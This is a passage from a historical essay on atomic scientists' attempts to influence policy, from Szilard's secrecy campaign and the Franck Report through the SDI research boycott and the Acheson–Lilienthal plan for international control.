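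Ord describes how secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists to the American bomb project, whose existence they inferred when well-known names vanished from the journals. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's most important contribution was creating the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Control of it passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials, and then to the army. The physicists had expected the system to be temporary, but by 1943 the army was using it to restrict what they could tell one another, and Szilard was among those who complained.

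### Einstein's letter and the German bomb

Szilard feared that Germany might build a bomb despite the secrecy, and he thought the Allies had to build one first. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. Einstein was an old friend, and The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany might be working on them, and it asked Roosevelt to support American research.

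Alexander Sachs, an acquaintance of the president, delivered the letter that autumn. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government scientist. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the committee authorised $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out. In the same account, an army officer on the committee told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that troop morale won wars in any case.

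The programme grew only after the MAUD report, written by British scientists in 1941, concluded that a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed the report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the findings. Lawrence and others urged Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, to act, and Bush obtained Roosevelt's approval once the report had officially arrived. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before the large-scale effort began in September 1942, and $1.8 billion in the next three.

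Hargittai writes that Einstein's letter "eventually led to" the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that it changed the timetable much, since the navy's research laboratory was already interested in fission and another committee would probably have formed. The sequence of events favours Wellerstein. Still, the British effort also began with two refugee physicists afraid of Hitler, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, and told the British government that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one too. Scientists' fear of Germany did help to start the American project, though more through this memorandum than through Einstein's letter.

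The fear of a German bomb had some basis. Germany had an official project early, and Ord notes that it spent more on its V-2 rockets than America spent on the bomb, so money alone did not rule out a German one. German physicists understood the use of plutonium by July 1940, and in April 1942 they achieved a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, about three months before the Americans did. But they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. One possible explanation is that half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. HistoryNet mentions another, the competing bureaucracies of the Nazi state, but points out that the rocket engineers overcame the same obstacle. Werner Heisenberg and other captured German physicists were incredulous when they heard about Hiroshima, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history by Mark Walker.

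In *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), Wellerstein says that the Manhattan Project's publicists exaggerated the "race with the Germans" after Hiroshima because it made a good story and seemed to justify the work. But the scientists had sincerely believed they were in a race. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

Ord thinks the decision to race was reasonable given what people knew at the time. He is more puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the German project until after the Normandy landings in 1944. People who thought a German bomb was the only good reason to build one needed to know whether Germany would succeed, but most had no way to find out. By the time the answer was available, the American project no longer depended on it. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany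 had no serious bomb project, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

### Bohr's proposal of 1944

From the start of the large programme, scientists had no recognised role in deciding its purpose. Roosevelt reserved policy for a small group that included the vice-president, the secretary of war and Bush. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy.

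Bohr was famous enough to go around this arrangement. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, visited Los Alamos, and concluded that the Soviet Union would get the bomb too and that an arms race would follow. He wanted Britain and America to tell Stalin about the project before they used the weapon, and to offer him a share in controlling it. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, quoted in *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Bohr argued that states would have to accept unusual openness about their industry and military preparations, and would do so only in exchange for a guarantee of common security. He suggested that scientists who knew one another across borders could make the first unofficial contacts.

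Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt separately in 1944. Churchill rejected the idea of approaching the Soviets outright. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with it and was optimistic that Churchill would come to agree too. A month later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and secretly agreed to maintain complete secrecy, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes this account from *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. Roosevelt may have changed his mind, or he may have been telling Bohr what he wanted to hear.

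In hindsight, the plan would have revealed little to Stalin, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Some of these spies were scientists who had decided for themselves that the Soviets should know, and Ord reports that Soviet recruiters found appeals to "the good of the world" more effective than money. Telling Stalin officially would mainly have shown goodwill. It is much less clear that this would have stopped him, since he had begun his own programme in 1943 and might have welcomed the offer and continued anyway.

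### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Szilard wanted to reach Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, but the president died in April. Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that scientists should advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression. According to Szilard, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the bomb project.

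Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he told Bush that the public would hardly support strict control of uranium unless atomic bombs "have actually been used in this war". Teller made much the same argument to him eighteen months later, when he refused to sign Szilard's petition. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for building the bomb, and Hargittai dates Szilard's doubts about using it to that time.

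Colleagues in Chicago argued against a surprise attack more systematically. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, chaired a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's Chicago branch. Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg were members, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) dates the report to 11 June 1945.

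Franck and his colleagues based their argument more on the bomb's future than on the war with Japan. Within ten years, they wrote, other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton that could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city. America was especially vulnerable because its population and industry were concentrated in a few large urban areas. They argued that its safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would damage the trust it required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations before any military use.

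The proposal went to the Interim Committee, the group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that advised on the bomb. On 1 June it had already concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee asked its Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton) whether a demonstration could end the war. The four replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that they wanted the government to inform its allies first. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its position.

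Von Hippel objects that the panel considered only how Japan would respond to a demonstration, whereas Franck's committee was worried about how the Soviet Union would respond to a surprise attack. This is a good criticism of the procedure, but it does not show that Franck's remedy would have worked. As von Hippel says, Stalin greatly accelerated his bomb programme after Hiroshima. But a successful public demonstration would also have proved to him that a bomb was feasible, and his programme was already two years old. Franck's committee correctly predicted an arms race, but its claim that a different first use might have prevented one remains untested.

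### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. Daniels had section chiefs show the questions to members of their groups, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff took part. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

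| Option, in shortened form | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
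| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Two of the options gave Japan another chance to surrender between a demonstration and full use, and 72% chose one of them, which can be read as support for restraint. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean either exploding a bomb over an empty bay or attacking a military target. If it meant attacking a target, 61% accepted an attack of some kind. Only 13% ruled out military use in that war altogether.

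Szilard meanwhile collected signatures for a petition to Truman. The Nuclear Museum notes that his first version asked the president not to use the bomb at all. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, had 70 signatures, including his own. It said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the Allies had published their terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. It also asked Truman to consider the danger of starting an arms race. By weakening the demand, Szilard brought the petition closer to what most of the polled scientists wanted.

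Truman probably never saw Szilard's petition. Ord says its main result was to encourage General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories. Hargittai suggests that Szilard also wanted to put the scientists' opposition on record, which he did. The Franck Report and the poll later became public through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch helped found after the war.

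Chicago produced most of this dissent because its scientists had more time to think about the bomb's use. By 1945 they had largely solved their main problem, designing reactors to make plutonium, while Los Alamos was still hurrying to finish the weapon. CERN Courier contrasts this with the slower pace at Chicago, where people had begun to discuss postwar nuclear energy. Compton also allowed Franck's committee to meet, and Szilard was there to organise people. Physicists at Los Alamos had discussed the arms race too, at length, with Bohr. Howard Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, recalled political meetings there as well. The known difference between Chicago and Los Alamos is in how much their scientists organised. Their private opinions may have differed less, but Daniels polled only his own laboratory.

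### Assessing the scientists' influence

Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions and some useful secrecy, but finds little evidence that his letter accelerated the American programme. Ord gives individuals more weight and thinks Szilard, Oliphant and a few others may have changed timetables by a year or more, though he warns that a list of influential people over-represents those whose actions happened to matter. He credits the scientists with significant foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

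Burja and Lerangis conclude that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker", because expertise, prestige and access were not enough for Szilard or Bohr. Langosco is more convinced by the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. Bush did understand them, and in 1940 he secured the support of generals, congressmen and a close aide of Roosevelt's before asking the president to approve a new weapons-research agency. Roosevelt approved it in under ten minutes.

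Oliphant was a foreigner with no authority in Washington, yet his visit helped to transform American policy in 1941. He was asking a government on the edge of war to build a weapon, whereas Bohr and Szilard were asking governments already at war to share one or hold it back. Bush lobbied Stimson hard for international control of the bomb, but despite his position and his knowledge of Washington, he got no further than Bohr and Szilard. A commenter on Langosco's post similarly argues that scientists tend to succeed when their conclusions suit what officials already want. The commenter also wonders whether Szilard might have prevailed if Roosevelt had lived a few days longer, but this seems unlikely given what Roosevelt had signed at Hyde Park.

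Ord thinks excluding scientists from policy was a large mistake, and that the government should have commissioned their written advice without having to follow it. Earlier advice might have led officials to think about the Soviet Union before they had a bomb ready to use. But in June 1945 the Interim Committee did ask four eminent physicists about a demonstration of the bomb, and they advised against relying on one.

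## Why some weapons scientists object and most carry on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos in December 1944. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including many who, like him, had joined because they feared a German bomb.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project solely to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. In his 1985 essay on leaving the project, quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, he recalled convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation would work. He never thought the Allies should use their bomb, even against the Germans.

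In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, Rotblat says that in March 1944 he heard General Groves remark over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Conversations with Niels Bohr about a future arms race added to his doubts. Once Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he had no reason to be there.

Rotblat's colleagues most often said they stayed on the project out of curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling conversations from forty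 years earlier, so his proportions are only impressions.

Secrecy made his departure less influential. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He refuted it easily, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat moved into medical physics so that he could decide how his work would be applied. But he wrote that, because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

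### Haber, Wiener and Sakharov

The German chemist Fritz Haber regarded weapons work as his duty. He had found a way to make ammonia, and hence fertiliser, from nitrogen in the air. During the First World War he put his Berlin institute at the army's service and directed the chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. Haber thought that releasing gas from cylinders got around the Hague ban on gas projectiles, according to *Scientists and War* (Crowley 2004), a report of a talk by the historian Daniel Kevles. Otto Hahn, whom Haber recruited, recalled objecting that gas was illegal. Haber replied that the French had used it first and that it would save lives by shortening the war.

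Haber is often credited with saying that a scientist belongs to the world in peacetime and to his country in war. This view makes responsibility a matter of citizenship and leaves the state to judge whether the cause is good. In 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish staff. Haber, who was of Jewish birth, resigned and died abroad the next year.

Chemists on the other side thought much as he did. The American Chemical Warfare Service involved about 700 chemists, and Kevles says that American gas chemists "displayed no moral anguish about their wartime role". But Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist working in neutral Switzerland, condemned gas warfare, and Haber accused him of harming Germany.

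The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Afterwards, a researcher at an aircraft company that was developing missiles asked him for a wartime report. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that he would publish no future work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He acknowledged that the company could get the report elsewhere, so his refusal was mainly a protest and a way to avoid taking part.

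Andrei Sakharov spent twenty years in the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. He wrote in his memoirs that he had considered the work essential because a balance with the United States would prevent war. After a successful hydrogen-bomb test in 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that such weapons would never explode over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin replied with a coarse joke implying that scientists should make the bomb and let others decide where to use it.

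By 1958 Sakharov had calculated that fallout from each megaton tested would eventually kill thousands of people, and he began trying to stop particular tests. He still believed in deterrence but thought some of the tests added nothing to it. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rebuked him in front of colleagues for meddling in politics. In 1962 Sakharov failed to stop a test he considered redundant, but he stayed in the programme. The authorities removed him from secret work only in 1968, after his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

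### Gusterson's study of the Livermore laboratory

Famous individuals reveal little about the thousands of people who design weapons for a living. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, began studying them in 1987, when he moved to Livermore, California, home of one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. He published the results as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996.

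Gusterson had no security clearance, and in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a talk about his research, he explains that the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he could enter. He began with one designer, who spent three hours telling him his life story and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. Gusterson also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and joined their sports league. This method suits a closed community, but it probably over-represents people who were sociable and content with their work.

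More of the scientists Gusterson met were liberals than conservatives, contrary to what he had expected, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. About 70% were active Christians. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked more about teamwork, the relaxed atmosphere and the equipment than about politics. In a *New York Times* interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he added that many found the physics intoxicating and that some wanted to fight communism.

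Nearly everyone told Gusterson that they thought about the ethics of their work but that their colleagues did not. He concluded that people did think about ethics but had nowhere at the laboratory to discuss it together, so a scientist with doubts could easily believe that nobody else had any. But Donald King, an administrator who quit the laboratory, thought most employees had taken the job because it paid well and had never given its morality much thought. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reproduces the passage in which Gusterson quotes him.

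Secrecy also affected the scientists' lives outside work. According to *Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review of the book, one woman learned what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. Security checks led some scientists to avoid anything that might look suspicious, such as attending a peace meeting. Leaving was also harder because scientists might not be able to show a new employer what they had done. "They've really mortgaged their careers to American national defense," Gusterson told MIT News in *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

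Nuclear tests were the high point of the work and a form of apprenticeship. A designer might prepare for eighteen months, and if the bomb exploded with the predicted force, he had shown that he understood it. Gusterson argues that this made designers feel in control of the bomb, and that they came to feel the same way about the whole system of deterrence. If so, they were mistaken, because a successful test is no evidence that governments will act sensibly in a crisis. But Gusterson inferred this link from how the designers talked, and they may have trusted deterrence for other reasons.

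### Deterrence work as a moral position

The designers justified their work because they believed that nuclear weapons prevent wars between great powers and that nobody would ever use the ones they designed. Gusterson recalled in Guernica that one scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons such as napalm and land mines because armies do use them, which would make the work immoral. Another, who had protested against the Vietnam War as a student, chose nuclear over conventional design for the same reason when physics jobs were scarce.

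This is a serious moral position, close to the one that took Rotblat to Los Alamos. His reason disappeared when it became clear that Germany had no bomb, whereas the Livermore designers faced an opponent with thousands. People who accept the argument can feel the same forward-looking responsibility as people who refuse weapons work.

Whether they are right depends on how much safer nuclear weapons make the world. Suppose, for illustration, that a war between great powers would kill 50 million people without nuclear weapons and 500 million with them. The weapons then save lives on average only if they make such a war less than a tenth as likely. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of 81 years without one would still have been about 44%. Even if deterrence works, another new warhead may add little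 to it, since the United States already had more than 20,000 when Gusterson arrived.

Another objection is that deterrence requires a sincere threat to kill enormous numbers of civilians, and making that threat may be wrong even if deterrence works. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence only conditionally, as a step towards disarmament. Some of the Christians at Livermore suffered when local churches attacked their work.

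MIT Technology Review's main criticism of Gusterson is that he describes these beliefs sympathetically without judging whether they are true. That is a fair complaint about a book on nuclear weapons, though his restraint may be why the designers talked to him. He told Dreifus that he had absorbed their ease with the bomb and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war, but his feelings, before or after, are not much evidence of the actual danger.

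### The pledge against missile-defence research

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against accepting SDI funding. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar one at the University of Illinois. Signers of the joint pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that taking part would lend their universities' prestige to a dubious programme while it was seeking support in Congress.

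By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and the organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Support varied between departments:

| Group | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton physics, faculty and senior researchers | 42 of 56 | 75% |
| Illinois physics faculty | 53 of 73 | 73% |
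| Princeton mathematics faculty | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Faculty of the top 20 physics departments combined | not given | 57% |
| Harvard physicists | not given | about 33% |

The Princeton figures come from a newspaper report, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, and the Illinois figure comes from Physics Today. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) gives the Harvard share. The combined figure comes from Kogut, in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986).

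Many physicists evidently thought that SDI was a bad idea but that studying it was acceptable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The earlier numbers therefore do not show that most physicists wanted to stop the research.

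Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. Pressure also came from the Pentagon, where an official told senators that he was not particularly interested in funding outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.

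The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. In the first months of 1986 the programme's university office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for about a tenth of them, so it could easily replace scientists who refused. Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor in *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* that he hoped to slow the programme's growth until Congress reconsidered it. Congress did give Reagan less than he asked for, but it was also worried about a large budget deficit and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

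The clearest effects were on universities and professional bodies. Physics Today reported that after the first protests, Cornell decided that researchers applying for SDI money must state in writing that the university did not permit classified research, and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The American Mathematical Society later balloted its members, and Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57% of those voting resolved that the society should not support the programme. The campaign also made it difficult to claim that scientists were united behind SDI.

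### Oaths and codes of ethics

Unlike the pledge, which concerned one programme, an oath or code is meant to apply throughout a career. In *Rogue Science*, Bloche (2003) observes that science had no equivalent of medicine's Hippocratic tradition. Scientific norms covered how to do research honestly but not what the results were for, and weapons treaties bound governments without making scientists personally responsible for research.

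Rotblat wanted young scientists to take an oath when they graduated. In 1999 he recommended one written by the American student branch of Pugwash. Those who sign it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". A weapons designer at Livermore could sign this sincerely, because he intends his work to prevent a war. Wording that ruled out nuclear weapons work would be clearer, but far fewer scientists would accept it.

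Later texts have the same difficulty. In 2015 chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Professional bodies can build the guidelines' nine elements, which include education, safety and security, and oversight, into their own codes. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for people who work in biology. These also cover institutions, which should know about possible misuse and train their staff. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary. They have a firmer basis than Rotblat's oath because treaties already prohibit chemical and biological weapons, so the guidelines do not have to settle whether making them is wrong.

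There is little evidence that codes of ethics change decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven short ethical dilemmas. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found no effect. The study could have missed a small effect, its dilemmas were hypothetical, and it tested only whether reading a code changes a private judgment. A code might still help someone who already wants to refuse by giving her something to cite to her employer.

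A later experiment on oaths was more encouraging. In 2024 Janis Zickfeld and colleagues reported on a game in which 21,506 people in Britain and America could evade tax for real money. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths tested raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But people who cheat on tax usually know that they are cheating. An oath can remind them of a standard they already accept, but that doesn't help when scientists disagree about whether the work is wrong.

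### Circumstances that favour objection

Scientists object more readily when they can work elsewhere. Rotblat could return to his university in Liverpool, and Wiener had a professorship at MIT. Peter Hagelstein, whose X-ray laser helped inspire SDI, resigned from Livermore in 1986, as The Scientist's *So They Say* reports, and joined MIT. The campaign against SDI offers a better comparison, because scientists with different employers opposed the same programme. University scientists pledged to refuse SDI money, while opponents at government and industrial laboratories circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the programme. Physics Today explains that laboratory staff had little control over their funding, so for some a pledge would have been almost a promise to resign.

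Colleagues also influence whether scientists object. The signers of the pledge could see how many people in their own departments agreed with them. According to Gusterson's essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, the only public dissenter on testing at Livermore in the late 1980s was Ray Kidder, who told Congress that the laboratory could keep weapons reliable without it. His long record as a designer made him harder to dismiss. His colleagues may have disagreed with him, and their silence does not show how many had doubts.

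Timing affects how hard it is to object and the reasons for doing so. For most scientists, signing the pledge meant forgoing grants they did not yet have, which is easier than leaving a project after years of work. Rotblat left when the project's original purpose disappeared, but colleagues who wanted to see the test had a reason to stay until it was over. Sakharov began to object after his main technical success, when the most important work was done and he had enough standing to be heard.

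Scientists outside a weapons programme can also object to it more easily, perhaps because their income and friendships do not depend on it. The chief scientist of the SDI office said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields that had nothing to do with the programme. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts. But in the poll of physicists, opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI, so distance from the programme did not simply mean ignorance of it.

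Seeing a weapon's effects up close can lead scientists to object to their work. Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched above-ground nuclear explosions. One found the result spectacular, and another was left with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. American designers who started after 1962 saw only underground tests, and those who started after 1992 have seen none.

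## Scientists in government and politics, 1945–1954

During the war, Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to suggest policy. After Hiroshima, members of Congress and journalists were eager to hear from them, because few other people could explain the bomb. The scientists used this new authority to influence the law on atomic energy, the American plan for international control and the debate about the hydrogen bomb. Their authority got them hearings and seats on committees, but no power over the officials who made the decisions.

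### The scientists' movement and the May–Johnson bill

In the autumn of 1945 younger scientists formed associations at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. According to von Hippel, they wanted to educate their fellow citizens about the policy questions that nuclear weapons raised. That December a group in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946, as The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* notes.

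Congress first had to decide who would run atomic research in peacetime. The War Department drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored in October 1945. Scientists, then at the height of their prestige, disagreed about it. The younger ones feared that it would put even university research under military secrecy, while Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly.

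About thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December, according to a historian quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). They opened an office staffed by volunteers and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. By the end of the year, the May–Johnson bill had stalled and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a rival bill that would put a civilian commission in charge.

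In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada revived support for military control of atomic energy. General Groves may have leaked the story himself, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the leak could also have come from the FBI. Congress kept the civilian commission but gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

The campaign for civilian control was the movement's clearest success. The scientists helped delay a bill that its sponsors had hoped to pass quickly, which gave its opponents time to write another. But liberals in Congress also wanted civilian control, and Truman came to support it, so the scientists were strengthening one side of an existing political dispute. The campaign also took much of their time. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 the scientists put far more effort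 into civilian control than into analysing American plans for international control.

Although the Act established civilian control, it also created a category of "restricted data" that covered information on weapons, fissionable material and atomic power, whoever had produced it. Officials could not share this information with a foreign government, even for industrial purposes, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that collaboration would continue after the war, but few members of Congress knew this.

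Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The Act was not the sole cause, since British ministers had wanted a bomb before it passed, but it removed their main reason to rely on the Americans. Full cooperation resumed only after Congress amended the Act in 1958.

### How far scientists' authority reached

The public admired the scientists but did not always believe them. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. Scientists repeatedly explained that there was no single secret, since the basic physics was public and the rest was industrial skill and money. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that these explanations had limited impact. Groves disagreed with Bush and other scientists about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and he was more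 persuasive because people assumed he had seen the secret evidence.

Scientists also irritated some politicians. After meeting Oppenheimer in October 1945, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. The diplomat George Kennan reported that members of the scientists' movement were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe think the bad impression Oppenheimer made on Truman limited his later role, but it cannot have limited it much, because at the end of 1946 Truman appointed him to the new commission's scientific advisory committee, which chose him as chairman.

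### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency in Tennessee. Three others were industrial executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who taught the group nuclear physics and drafted much of its plan.

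Most people who had considered the problem wanted states to renounce atomic bombs and let inspectors check that they complied. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* why they gave up on this idea. Making fuel for power stations involves much the same work as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. They would also need to know as much as the engineers who might be deceiving them. One uranium-enrichment plant might require 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank, and few able scientists would want such a job. Each government's suspicion that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

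The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run everything dangerous, which meant uranium and thorium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If inspectors enforcing an ordinary ban on bombs found a national uranium mine, the government could say the ore was for power stations, and the inspectors would have to prove otherwise. Under the consultants' plan, no government could lawfully run such a mine, so finding one would be enough to raise the alarm. The Authority's staff would also do advanced research, which would attract better people than police work would and help them notice new ways to make a bomb.

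The Authority could not have stopped a government from seizing the plants on its territory, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. Instead, the Authority would distribute plants and stockpiles so that other countries had similar ones on their territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says other countries would have at least a year's warning, because a government that seized a plant would need that long to make enough weapons to influence a war. The plan thus replaced the danger of a surprise attack with the danger of a race to build bombs, in which the United States would have the most experienced bomb-makers.

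The consultants wanted to leave part of the industry to states and companies, which could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and could run small reactors and eventually power stations on "denatured" fuel. The Authority would add other isotopes to this fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this process, but estimated that it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power station into a few bombs. This was too optimistic, since fuel cannot really be made safe in this way, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out.

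Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages and could go on making bombs at first. Acheson's committee thought the earliest disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. Groves, a member of the committee, signed its letter praising the plan, although he had opposed appointing the consultants and thought America should not give up the bomb while war remained possible. He conceded little by signing, since the letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

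### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and insisted on changing it. The scientists disliked his appointment but had no effective response. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had met "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

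| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The Authority owns and runs the mines | Private industry does more of the mining and refining, under the Authority's supervision | Stays in national hands |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
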